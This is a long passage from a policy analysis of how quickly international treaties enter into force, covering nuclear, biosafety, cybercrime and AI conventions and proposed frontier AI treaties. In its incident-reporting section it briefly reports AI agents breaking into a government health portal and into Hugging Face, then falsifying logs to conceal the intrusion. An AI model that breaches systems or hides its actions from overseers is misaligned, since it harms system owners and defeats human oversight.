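Much of the drafting, however, was already done. The International Atomic Energy Agency had published guidelines on mutual assistance in 1984 and on reporting accidents in 1985. In July and August 1986, government experts turned these into treaty texts in about four weeks. Without the guidelines, they would probably not have finished by September.

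The notification convention was also easy to join. The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) allowed a state to consent by signature alone, without separate ratification, or to apply the convention provisionally while its parliament considered it. These shortcuts help explain how the convention got its three consents almost at once.

The convention imposes only light duties on states and does not require anyone to make a reactor safer. A state must notify others "forthwith" if an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release could matter for safety in another country. The convention sets no deadline in hours, and the state that had the accident makes the first judgement about whether it must notify others. That state must then share the information it has and keep a contact point available at all times.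 A state can refuse to accept arbitration or the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice.

This suited the Soviet Union, which signed both conventions on the day of adoption and ratified them that December. Its government had been widely condemned for its silence, and joining let it show that it had changed without having to open its reactors to inspectors.

The notification convention brought in the states it needed. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency lists 31 parties to the convention with a nuclear power plant in operation, which appears to be every country that has one. The convention's coverage is therefore much better than its membership of two thirds of the world's states suggests. North Korea, which has run a reactor to make plutonium for weapons, is not listed as a party.

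A disaster does not always lead to a treaty. None followed the partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Little radiation escaped, and none threatened another country, so other governments had less reason to demand binding rules. The accident did contribute to the work on guidelines that the drafters used in 1986, but governments preferred to keep those guidelines voluntary until the worse accident at Chernobyl that year.

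The Fukushima disaster of March 2011 was much more serious, yet governments responded with a voluntary action plan. Switzerland then proposed amending the Convention on Nuclear Safety, a 1994 treaty on how countries regulate their reactors. The amendment would have required new plants to be designed to prevent long-term contamination, and operators to upgrade old plants towards the same standard. The United States and Russia were among the opponents. In February 2015 governments settled for a non-binding declaration.

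The Fukushima disaster sped up the entry into force of a 1997 convention that provides extra money for victims of nuclear accidents. The convention could take effect only when five states with enough reactor capacity had joined. Japan ratified it in January 2015, and it took effect in April, more than seventeen years after adoption. American officials had pressed Japan to join, so the disaster was probably not the only reason Japan ratified.

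Even after Chernobyl, governments were slow to agree on stricter rules. They adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety eight years after the explosion, and it took another 28 months to enter into force. It relies on reports and peer review, with no inspections or penalties. The two conventions of 1986 were quick partly because governments left the difficult question of reactor safety for later.

Three accidents are too few to show which of these conditions mattered most, but only Chernobyl spread serious contamination across borders when no notification treaty existed and a draft was already available. The other two suggest that a disaster makes governments want to act quickly, and that they then choose whatever is ready and requires little of them, which may just as easily be a voluntary plan as a treaty.

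### Trade in modified organisms

The Cartagena Protocol of January 2000 covers living genetically modified organisms, such as seeds, which were already on the market. Before an exporter first ships modified seeds for planting, the importing country must receive information about them and agree to the shipment. Modified grain for food or animal feed faces lighter rules.

The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety needed fifty ratifications to take effect. Palau deposited the fiftieth in June 2003, about 40 months after adoption, and the protocol took effect that September. It now has 173 parties, including a large majority of the world's countries.

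The United States, Argentina and Canada have not ratified the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, though they were the main producers of the genetically modified crops it was written to regulate. In 2000 the United States grew about 68 per cent of the world's genetically modified crops by area, Argentina 23 per cent and Canada 7 per cent, for a total of about 98 per cent.

The United States' absence from the protocol matters less than its absence from a test ban would, because the protocol works mainly through importers. An American company that wants to sell seeds in a member country needs that country's consent whether or not the United States is a party. Negotiators could therefore regulate the technology without its main producers.

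The protocol's effect was still limited because some exporters had not joined it. In 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina challenged the European Union's restrictions on modified crops at the World Trade Organization. The panel declined to apply the protocol because the three countries were not parties to it, and they won much of their case in 2006.

The European Union wanted the protocol because the treaty supported cautious rules like the EU's own, and the United States opposed it because those rules threatened American exports. In *Distributional Conflict Between Powerful States and International Treaty Ratification* (2013), the political scientists Christina Schneider and Johannes Urpelainen argue that powerful states which disagree about a treaty use their influence over weaker states to win or prevent ratifications. They found that countries under stronger EU influence were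 more likely to ratify the protocol, and those under stronger American influence were less likely to.

The pattern fits their argument, but influence is hard to separate from shared interests. An African country that sells food to Europe might fear losing customers if modified crops spread into its fields, and would then want the protocol even without European pressure.

European encouragement may have sped up some ratifications while American opposition slowed others, so the net effect of this rivalry could be small. The protocol's pace does not seem exceptional, since it took 40 months to reach 50 parties, while the high seas treaty took 27 months to reach 60.

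### Two cybercrime conventions

The Budapest Convention on cybercrime, which opened for signature in November 2001, requires the countries that join it to outlaw acts such as hacking and computer fraud. Their police must also be able to preserve electronic evidence and share it with other countries in the convention. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation that now has 46 member states and is separate from the European Union, drafted the convention with help from the United States, Canada, Japan and South Africa.

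The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime needed five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members, to take effect. Albania, Croatia, Estonia, Hungary and Lithuania ratified it within 28 months of its opening for signature, and it took effect in July 2004. None of the five was a major computing power. The United States ratified it in 2006, when it already had broadly similar laws and its prosecutors wanted evidence from abroad.

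About eighty countries have now joined, mostly long after the convention took effect. Kazakhstan joined on 14 October 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026). A low threshold let a small group start using the convention, and others then joined because it was useful to police.

Russia, China and India have not joined the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime. Russia objected to a clause that lets investigators obtain some data stored in another country without asking that country's government. It also wanted a treaty negotiated at the United Nations, where it would have more say than it had over a text written in Strasbourg. Their absence leaves a serious gap, because criminals can work from a country that doesn't cooperate.

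Russia's efforts led to the UN cybercrime convention, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024. It opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025, and around seventy states signed at the ceremony, including Russia and China but not the United States. The convention needs forty ratifications to enter into force, eight times as many as the Budapest Convention needed, and is not yet in force.

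Rights groups and technology companies have criticised the UN Convention against Cybercrime for giving governments wide powers to collect data with weak safeguards. Countries that already belong to the Budapest Convention also have less need of the UN treaty to get help with foreign investigations. A rival treaty can give undecided countries a choice of sponsors, but it does not necessarily bring the sponsors into the same treaty.

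### The Council of Europe AI convention

The Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law has the same ratification threshold for entry into force as the Budapest Convention. Governments adopted the text on 17 May 2024, and it opened for signature on 5 September. It requires parties to ensure that the use of AI respects human rights and to assess and reduce the risks. It is the first binding international treaty specifically on AI, but it has not yet entered into force.

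Twenty-one states and organisations have signed the convention, most recently Albania on 15 June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The European Union ratified it on 15 May 2026 and Bosnia and Herzegovina on 28 October. The Council of Europe's November list shows no further ratifications. The convention therefore has two of the five ratifications it needs to enter into force. Three of the five must come from Council member states, and only Bosnia and Herzegovina's counts towards these because the European Union is not a member.

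Britain, France, Norway and Moldova did not ratify the convention, and it did not take effect on 1 November 2025, although some websites report otherwise. Werner (2024), *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*, an article for the auditing firm BABL AI, made both claims in an update added in August 2025. France has not even signed in its own name, according to the signature dates in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*.

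The AI convention is gaining ratifications more slowly than the Budapest Convention on cybercrime did. The Budapest Convention received its first ratification after seven months and had four after 26 months. The AI convention received its first after 20 months and had two after nearly 26. Once it has the required ratifications, it takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. Three more suitable ratifications in December 2026 would therefore bring it into force on 1 April 2027, about 31 months after it opened for signature, the same as the Budapest Convention.

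The convention's obligations are light, so they cannot easily explain the delay. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the convention frames its duties as principles for each country to put into effect through its own laws. Parties can either apply these principles to private companies, as Norway and the European Union have declared they will, or take "other appropriate measures", as Ukraine has. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects the exemption of most private-sector activity to limit the convention's effectiveness. The convention also exempts national security systems, as The Loop's *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us about global AI* points out.

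The convention also does not single out the most capable models. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that eight of the twenty jurisdictions had negotiated or signed the convention, and that none of them took on an obligation aimed at general-purpose AI by doing so.

The international lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the convention "expressive hard law". He means that it has the form of a binding treaty but so far works mainly as a signal, according to *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio. A government gains a reputation for supporting human rights when it signs, and gains little more by ratifying. Ratification would also help start a conference of the parties, which could interpret the convention and monitor how members carry it out. Governments that see AI as a matter of industrial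 policy or security may not want that, especially if their competitors stay out.

This explanation is plausible for the United States or Britain. It fits Andorra, Iceland and San Marino less well, since they signed on the first day and have little AI industry to protect. They may have had more urgent things to do. Bosnia ratified the AI convention on the same day as two others, on organ trafficking and the protection of lawyers, which looks more like clearing a backlog than responding to events in AI. Portfolio describes a fierce public argument in September 2026 about whether AI could escape human control, but no rush of ratifications has followed.

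The European Union could go ahead more easily because it already had its own AI law, which it will use to carry out the convention. The European Parliament approved the convention by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to dnoticias.pt's *Parlamento Europeu aprova assinatura de acordo sobre inteligência artificial*.

The Union's participation may also make the threshold harder to meet. All 27 of its member states belong to the Council of Europe, but none has signed separately. France, Germany and Italy take part only through the Union, although a Council of Europe leaflet counts "all G7 members" among the signatories. If no Union member joins separately, the three required Council members must come from the 19 outside the Union, 15 of which have signed. Four of the first five ratifications of the Budapest Convention came from countries that now belong to the Union.

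The countries most likely to ratify next are probably those hoping to join the European Union, such as Albania, Moldova, Montenegro and North Macedonia, which have to align their laws with EU law anyway. Their ratifications could bring the convention into force without ratification by any country that builds frontier AI. The United States has signed but not ratified, and China has not signed.

China is backing a different institution. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create a World AI Cooperation Organization, according to The Straits Times' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. The signatories included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, none of which has signed the Council of Europe convention. A country could join both agreements, since they do different things. But the split resembles the one over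 cybercrime, where each side has recruited members without bringing in its main rivals.

### Thresholds and necessary states

The table compares the threshold, speed and membership of the main treaties. Times run from adoption, and the last column lists important states that have not ratified.

| Treaty | Threshold | Time to entry into force | Parties (approx.) | Important states outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
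| Partial Test Ban | 3 named states | 2 months | 125 | France, China |
| Outer Space Treaty | 5 states, including 3 named | 10 months | 118 | None of the largest space powers |
| Moon Agreement | Any 5 states | 55 months | 17 | United States, Russia, China, India, Japan |
| Early Notification | Any 3 states | 1 month | 136 | None with a nuclear power plant |
| Blinding lasers | Any 20 states | 34 months | 110 | None of the largest military powers |
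| Comprehensive Test Ban | 44 named states | Not in force | 178 ratifications | 9 of the 44, including the United States, China and Russia |
| Cartagena Protocol | Any 50 states | 43 months | 173 | United States, Canada, Argentina |
| Budapest Convention | 5 states, including 3 Council of Europe members | 32 months | 80 | Russia, China, India |
| AI convention | 5 parties, including 3 Council of Europe members | Not in force after 30 months | 2 ratifications | United States, China, Britain |

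A treaty that needs only a few states to join can still take years to enter into force. The Moon Agreement needed five states and took more than four years, while the Early Notification convention needed three and took a month.

The United Nations handbook warns that requiring particular states to ratify a treaty before it takes effect normally causes delay, but two of the fastest treaties in the table had such a clause. The named states had written the texts together and wanted them in force, so they did not need persuading to join. The clause ensured that neither superpower would be bound before the other. The same clause in the Moon Agreement would have kept it from ever taking effect.

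Treaties that any group of states can bring into force avoid such vetoes, but the necessary states may not join. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons took effect in January 2021 after fifty ratifications, but no nuclear-armed state has joined. The conventions on accidents and blinding lasers had the same kind of threshold and did better because they required the necessary states to give up very little.

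The table includes no treaty under which the necessary states quickly gave up something they valued highly. The Partial Test Ban comes closest, but its parties could keep testing underground. The Chemical Weapons Convention required the United States and Russia to destroy large stockpiles, but it was slow to take effect, and Russia joined only afterwards.

Negotiators have sometimes set a threshold for entry into force that falls between a simple count of ratifications and a list of required states. The Convention on Nuclear Safety needed 22 ratifications, including 17 from states with a nuclear installation. This brought in much of the industry without naming particular states, and no single state could block the treaty. The Montreal Protocol used a similar threshold based on shares of consumption, and the Paris Agreement used one based on shares of emissions.

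Such thresholds work less well when one country dominates a technology. In 2000, the United States had 68 per cent of the world's area of genetically modified crops. If the Cartagena Protocol had required ratification by states with more than 32 per cent of that area, the United States could have blocked it alone.

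## What a frontier AI treaty would ask and whose consent it needs

Most frontier AI development takes place in the United States and China, so a treaty to limit it would need both countries' consent. Researchers have proposed several such treaties since 2023, ranging from a ban on the most powerful systems to compulsory audits of them. The two governments are discussing a much smaller measure, a way to warn each other about accidents.

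Most of the proposals measure AI development by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and compute is easier to police than ideas because large training runs need thousands of specialised chips.

### A ban on the largest training runs

The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group. Its draft treaty aims to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at every mental task, until developers can build it safely. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a limit developers already exceed. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, for example, took about four times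 as much computation.

Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either side could refuse. Owners would have to move any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into a monitored building. Governments would also have to ban research that makes AI more capable and punish people who carry it out.

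These obligations would fall mainly on the United States and China, but other countries would have to accept a good deal too. Under the draft, the two powers would form an Executive Council that could amend the treaty whenever they agreed, without any other party ratifying the change. Under the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, each government decides whether to ratify an amendment. The Council's power to amend would help the rules keep up with the technology, but a parliament in Brazil or India would have to approve a text that two foreign governments could later rewrite.

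Parties would also agree to let one another sabotage or bomb AI facilities as a last resort to stop someone from building superintelligence, and would promise not to retaliate if the attack was measured. Countries outside the treaty would therefore face a far greater threat than a trade ban. But a penalty encourages states to join only if joining protects them from it, and parties could be attacked too. A government that complied would still have to trust others to judge the evidence correctly.

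The draft allows up to 20 surprise inspections in a country each year, with access within 24 hours. However, the Executive Council must approve each one unanimously, whereas under the Chemical Weapons Convention a surprise inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote to stop it. The United States and China could therefore each block an inspection of their own sites, so both would depend heavily on their own intelligence services. The draft forbids parties to interfere with satellites and other remote monitoring.

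Taiwan is a further difficulty because it makes most of the world's AI chips, but China would not accept it as a party to the treaty. Scher and colleagues suggest copying an arrangement for nuclear inspections, under which Taiwan admits inspectors through an agreement with the United States and the IAEA. The treaty would then depend on Taiwan's consent, which no depositary could record.

### Which states would have to ratify

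None of the draft's fifteen articles covers entry into force, so negotiators would have to choose a rule. The simplest would bring the treaty into force once the United States and China had both ratified it, much as the Partial Test Ban Treaty required ratification by its three original parties. Neither country would then have to stop before the other, and no third country could delay them.

Participation by the United States and China alone would be enough only at first. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They expect developers elsewhere would catch up in a couple of years if both countries stopped. Other countries with enough chips and researchers would have to join within that time, or the United States and China would have to stop them by other means. The treaty would not need near-universal participation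 at that stage, but a few slow ratifications could matter a great deal.

A wider rule would be riskier. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that China and all the NATO countries sign, which makes 33 states. He does not propose that all of them must ratify before the treaty takes effect. If they had to, and each had an independent 95 per cent chance of doing so within ten years, as in the earlier test-ban example, the chance of success would be:

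0.95³³ ≈ 18 per cent

NATO members do not reliably ratify together, even when admitting an ally. Sweden waited 20 months for all of them to approve its membership, mostly because Türkiye and Hungary delayed.

Negotiators could instead have the treaty take effect once it is ratified by states that together hold a given share of the world's AI chips, as the Montreal Protocol did with consumption of CFCs. This would avoid naming the states that must ratify, but a country with more than half of the chips could still prevent any threshold of 50 per cent or more from being met.

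### Audits instead of a ban

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the proposals published since 2023 and recommended a "conditional" treaty, which would let developers train models above a compute threshold only under strict oversight. Auditors would examine the models and each developer's risk management and security against theft. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, could pause development if the risk was unacceptable.

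This would restrict companies less than a ban, because they could keep building as long as the auditors were satisfied. But governments would have to concede more than it may seem, since each would have to let an international network stop one of its leading companies. In many countries that would require a new law.

Negotiators would also have to agree on the threshold, and the proposals are far apart:

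| Proposal or law | Compute threshold (FLOP) | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil's treaty | 10²¹ | Regulation |
| Bilge's treaty | 10²³ | Only a joint international laboratory may develop models |
| Trager and colleagues' proposal | 10²⁴ | Regulation |
| PauseAI's proposal | 10²⁵ | Regulation |
| European Union's AI Act | 10²⁵ | Extra duties for "systemic risk" |
| President Biden's 2023 order | 10²⁶ | Reporting to the government |

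The highest figure is 100,000 times the lowest. The laws generally set higher thresholds than the treaty proposals, which suggests that governments have been less willing to regulate than the researchers would like.

The audits are a weaker point. Scholefield and colleagues report that researchers do not yet know how to test models reliably and comprehensively, and that the British institute has said its tests cannot certify a system as safe. Two governments could therefore look at the same results and disagree about whether to pause. A state might ratify such a treaty fairly easily because it expected the auditors never to stop anything, and the treaty would then change little.

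### How long the treaty lasts and how states leave

A government risks less by joining a treaty it can leave, so exit rules can affect how readily states ratify. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a state would have to give 12 months' notice before leaving and, during that time, hand over or permanently disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. After it left, others could still attack it if they had evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence.

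The draft treaty makes it hard for countries to leave because a single withdrawal could restart the AI race. But a legislature would know that its consent would be nearly irreversible. By comparison, the United States only had to give notice and wait to leave the Paris Agreement.

Finke recommends making it easier to leave the treaty, with four months' notice. He imagines a country outside the treaty starting to build a data centre that could match the parties' best. Developers have built one frontier facility in about four months, so a longer notice period could leave the parties behind. Among 86 international agreements in an earlier study, only about 28 per cent had notice periods of four months or less.

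His treaty would also expire. A new organisation would spend five years working out under what conditions governments could safely relax the limits. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the treaty for two years or end it. A time limit might reassure legislators who doubt that the danger is real, but as Finke points out, companies could spend the last years preparing to race again.

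Finke assumes a limit on compute but no ban on research, so AI would keep improving while the treaty was in force. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for five years:

3⁵ = 243

A permitted training run in the fifth year could then achieve what would have taken 243 times as much compute at the start. The true figure could be lower, because the limit might itself slow research by restricting experiments. Still, the calculation explains why Scher and colleagues also want to restrict research, even though research is much harder to monitor than chips and restricting it would give more people a reason to oppose ratification.

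### A treaty on reporting incidents

A much narrower treaty would only require governments to warn each other about serious AI incidents. The 1986 convention on nuclear accidents is the obvious model. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that the US and Chinese governments would first have to make their own companies report incidents. They would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to pass on, and employ technical staff to handle the reports.

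Triolo expects one trigger to be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Australia reported a similar case in 2026, saying that an agent from the American company OpenAI had breached a government health portal.

Governments could quickly agree to report AI incidents to each other because this would not stop anyone from building anything. The reports would also be useful, for example if a government needed to know whether a cyberattack was deliberate. But AI incidents are easier to hide than nuclear ones because they leave no fallout for other countries to detect, and a government cannot report an incident that both it and the AI company involved have missed. When nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, they tried to conceal it by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report that VOA cites.

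The table gives a rough judgement of how quickly each proposal could take effect and how much it would change.

| Proposal | Necessary states | Likely speed | What would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP, with limits on research | United States and China, then other capable states within about two years, plus Taiwan's cooperation | Slow unless both leaders want it urgently | The largest training runs would stop |
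| Audits above a threshold | States whose companies train such models | Slow where governments need new powers over companies | Depends on whether audits can detect danger |
| Five-year compute limit | United States and China at least | Perhaps faster than a permanent ban | AI would improve more slowly |
| Incident reporting | United States and China at least | Possibly a few months | Governments would respond sooner, but development would continue |

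### When a leading state would join

A state that expects to win a race has a reason to reject a treaty that stops it. In *Part III* of a report on hardware that could enforce AI agreements, Aarne and Petrie (2025) use a simple model to examine when such a state might join anyway. They designed the model mainly to test whether two rivals would keep an agreement, but they apply the same reasoning to joining one.

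The model has two states and these payoffs:

- An equal agreement that both states keep is worth 1 to each.
- Winning the race without a catastrophe is worth U(W), which is more than 1.
- Losing the race is worth 0, and so is a catastrophe such as a great-power war or a loss of control over AI.

P(doom) is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and P(W | D) is the chance that a state wins if it refuses to cooperate. The state does better by joining when:

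U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W | D) < 1

As an example, Aarne and Petrie set U(W) at 1.5 and P(doom) at 0.1. The state should then join if its chance of winning is below 1 ÷ (1.5 × 0.9), or about 74 per cent.

They go on to say that a state with an 80 per cent chance of winning might still join, given plausible values. Their own example gives the opposite answer:

1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08

The state would narrowly choose to stay out, because 1.08 is greater than 1. It would join if it put the risk of catastrophe at more than 17 per cent rather than 10, or if it valued winning at less than about 1.39.

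The weaker state could also offer the leader concessions to join. It has a 20 per cent chance of winning a race, so racing is worth only 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27 to it, while an equal agreement is worth 1. It could give up a little over 0.08, enough to persuade the leader, and still be much better off than in a race. Aarne and Petrie mention such concessions but don't say what they might be.

The answer depends heavily on how much a state values winning. The table shows how high P(doom) must be before a state would join.

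| Value of winning, U(W) | 60% chance of winning | 80% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | Joins at any risk | Joins at any risk | 7% |
| 1.5 | Joins at any risk | 17% | 26% |
| 2 | 17% | 38% | 44% |
| 3 | 44% | 58% | 63% |

Aarne and Petrie chose 1.5 as a compromise. A state that cared only about keeping what it has would put the value near 1, while one that valued every gain in territory and resources equally would put it between 2 and 10. Nobody has measured where the American or Chinese government falls in this range. At 3 or more, a confident leader would join only if it thought catastrophe more likely than not.

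The P(doom) figure is also a doubtful guide to what governments will do. It draws on a 2023 survey in which the median machine learning researcher put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5 per cent or more. Aarne and Petrie doubled this because they were considering an uncontrolled race and included lesser catastrophes. But a state acts on its own leaders' estimate of the risk, which may be much lower. Aarne and Petrie reply that governments that saw little risk would not be negotiating at all. That is fair, but it means the model assumes much of the concern that a treaty would need.

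Two other simplifications make joining look too attractive. In the model, losing to a rival is no better than extinction, which Aarne and Petrie concede is unrealistic. If losing were worth 0.3, the race in the example would be worth 1.13 to the leader instead of 1.08. The agreement is also certain to work once both sides join. If there were a 10 per cent chance that the other side cheated and won, joining would be worth only 0.9, and the state in the original example should join only if its chance of winning was below 67 per cent.

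Better verification would reduce the risk of cheating, but it would not shrink a lead that a state already has when it decides whether to join. It may therefore be more useful for maintaining a treaty than for starting one.

### Where governments stood in late 2026

President Trump seems to believe that the United States has a strong chance of winning the AI race. In September 2026 he said the country led China by at least a year and was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Finke puts the lead at about seven months. If American leaders overestimate their lead, they will demand too much in return for joining a treaty.

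He made these remarks after a summit in Washington with China's president, Xi Jinping, where the two governments agreed to create a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue. The American side calls the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue because Trump prefers the term "super intelligence". The White House said the dialogue would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

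On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of the AI dialogue with China, said that work had begun. He also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). It is unclear whether the dialogue has held a formal first session.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The agreement goes further than a 2024 understanding between the two countries, which covered only nuclear weapons. But Bessent also said it would not affect their competition over AI. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer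 China-US relations* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, reported more generally that Xi wanted AI to remain under human control.

The leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reports that a new American rule further restricting China's access to advanced AI chips took effect on the day they met. Trump told Fox News that both leaders want AI regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. That is consistent with his refusal to slow down, because a government can regulate how armies use AI without limiting how fast companies improve it.

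These steps resemble the early stages of one route that Scher and colleagues describe for reaching their treaty. Those stages include a joint declaration by the two presidents, secure communication between officials, and advance notice of large training runs. The third stage brings negotiations on limits and tests of verification. The two countries have started some of the early work, but neither has announced a commitment to limit training. VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former American security official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that current relations allow.

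More than twenty leaders made a joint call on AI in September, but the United States, China, Britain and France did not take part. A second call, from Paris in November, is non-binding, and reports differ on who signed it. Neither call needs ratification, so even a complete list of supporters would show only which governments might be willing to negotiate. China says it wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. A central UN role could bring more countries into the negotiation, but would probably make it slower.

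### Getting a treaty approved in the United States

An American president could probably agree to exchange incident reports without a new vote in Congress if existing law let officials share the information. The United States could then act within weeks. But if the agreement also required companies to report incidents, Congress would have to pass a law unless an existing one already let the government demand those reports. Without such a law, an executive agreement might oblige the government to share only what it happened to know.

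A ban on training would realistically have to involve Congress. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires every party to penalise forbidden research and pass any laws needed to do so. If the president submitted it to the Senate as a treaty, it would therefore need a new statute as well as a two-thirds vote, and treaties that need new statutes have tended to take longer to ratify.

A congressional-executive agreement looks better suited to a ban, because Congress could approve the agreement and pass the necessary rules for companies in one bill. Ending Senate debate on a bill usually takes 60 votes, seven fewer than a treaty needs if every senator votes, though the House of Representatives would also have to pass the bill.

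Letting the Executive Council amend the treaty could cause trouble under either procedure. An American president and a Chinese leader could agree to lower the training limit years after Congress had approved the original text. Senators would probably consent only if they could approve major changes themselves, and the treaty would then adapt less quickly.

Neither procedure helps if the president does not want the treaty. Trump has two years left in office, and despite his party's losses in the November 2026 midterm elections, he still decides which treaties to negotiate and send to the Senate.

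China's formal procedure is less of an obstacle. The Standing Committee of its legislature approves important treaties and can act quickly once the leadership has decided. But China took more than four and a half years to ratify the Kigali Amendment, so a compliant legislature does not guarantee fast ratification.

### Treaty time and AI progress

Even a treaty that governments ratified quickly by ordinary standards might arrive late for AI. One common measure of AI progress is the length of the tasks models can complete, based on how long a skilled person would need. METR, which tests AI models, reports the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Estimates in 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic suggest that task length is doubling about every four months.

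The table applies that rate to the time some earlier treaties took to enter into force.

| Treaty and period | Months | Doublings | A one-hour task becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Notification, from adoption | 1 | 0.25 | 1.2 hours |
| Paris Agreement, from adoption | 11 | 2.75 | 6.7 hours |
| High seas treaty, from opening for signature | 28 | 7 | 128 hours |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, from adoption | 56 | 14 | 16,384 hours |

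At 40 hours a week, 128 hours is a little over three weeks of work, and 16,384 hours is nearly eight years. The high seas treaty took 31 months, counted from adoption like the others, which is nearly eight doublings. These figures exclude the negotiations, which often take longer than ratification.

The results for the longer periods are too uncertain to use as forecasts. METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours because it has too few tasks that long, and the best models had reached that level by spring 2026. The tests also consist largely of software work, so they are weaker evidence of other abilities. The results also depend heavily on the doubling time, which averaged about seven months between 2019 and 2025. At that rate, the 28 months of the high seas treaty would bring only four doublings, and the length of task a model can complete would grow from one hour to 16 instead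 of 128.

Longer tasks do not make every treaty out of date. A duty to report accidents would be just as useful after seven doublings, and perhaps more so. A numerical limit on training is more vulnerable, and the threefold yearly fall in the compute needed for a given ability is a better guide to how quickly it would weaken. Over 28 months, that fall would be:

3^(28/12) ≈ 13

If a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP took 28 months to come into force, it would then allow models that would have needed about 13 times as much compute when the treaty opened for signature. If it took 11 months, as the Paris Agreement did, they would have needed about 2.7 times as much.

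Companies could also use the wait to train as many powerful models as possible before the ban began. Scher and colleagues partly deal with this by setting a lower cap, 10²³ FLOP, on further training of models that already exist when the treaty takes effect. The technical body they propose could tighten the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it.

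## Can the conditions be reproduced for frontier AI?

The hopeful argument for a fast AI treaty has four premises:

1. Treaties that states ratified quickly had certain conditions in common, such as payments, penalties for outsiders, an organised campaign or a recent disaster.
2. Those conditions made ratification fast.
3. The same conditions exist for frontier AI, or governments and campaigners can build them.
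4. The resulting speed would extend to the necessary states, above all the United States and China.

The first premise is only roughly true. States ratified the children's convention quickly without payments or penalties, and many joined the Kigali Amendment long before its trade ban was due to take effect. The second premise is true only in a limited sense, because most of these conditions sped up ratification by governments that were already willing. A well-funded campaign did little for the migrant workers convention, which destination countries did not want. Even if both premises were completely true, they would only show what worked for ozone or landmines. Whether the same conditions would work for AI depends on the other two premises.

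### Sharing AI's benefits

International bodies already attract members by offering technology. The organisation that inspects chemical plants also supports peaceful uses of chemistry, and the IAEA helps its members use nuclear energy. Wasil and colleagues suggest that an AI agreement could share safe applications of AI in the same way. For example, a government might get access to an advanced model for its health service or computing power for its universities.

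Most countries should need little compensation to join. The ozone fund had to pay for converting factories, but a country with no frontier developer gives up almost nothing when it promises not to train frontier models. Its main burdens would be a new law and some inspections.

Computing power is an awkward gift, though. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a cluster of 1,000 would cost about $31 million. Giving one to each of a hundred countries would cost about $3.1 billion, more than three times the ozone fund's largest three-year budget, before anyone had paid for buildings or electricity. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If a training run achieved 40 per cent of that, each cluster could reach the 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues in:

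10²⁴ ÷ (0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 1,000) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

The treaty would then spread the equipment it was meant to control. This has happened with nuclear aid. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

Donors could keep the chips at home and let other countries use them remotely, which would make large training runs easier to spot. But donors could also cut off a recipient's access. Global Times reports, for example, that on 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers.

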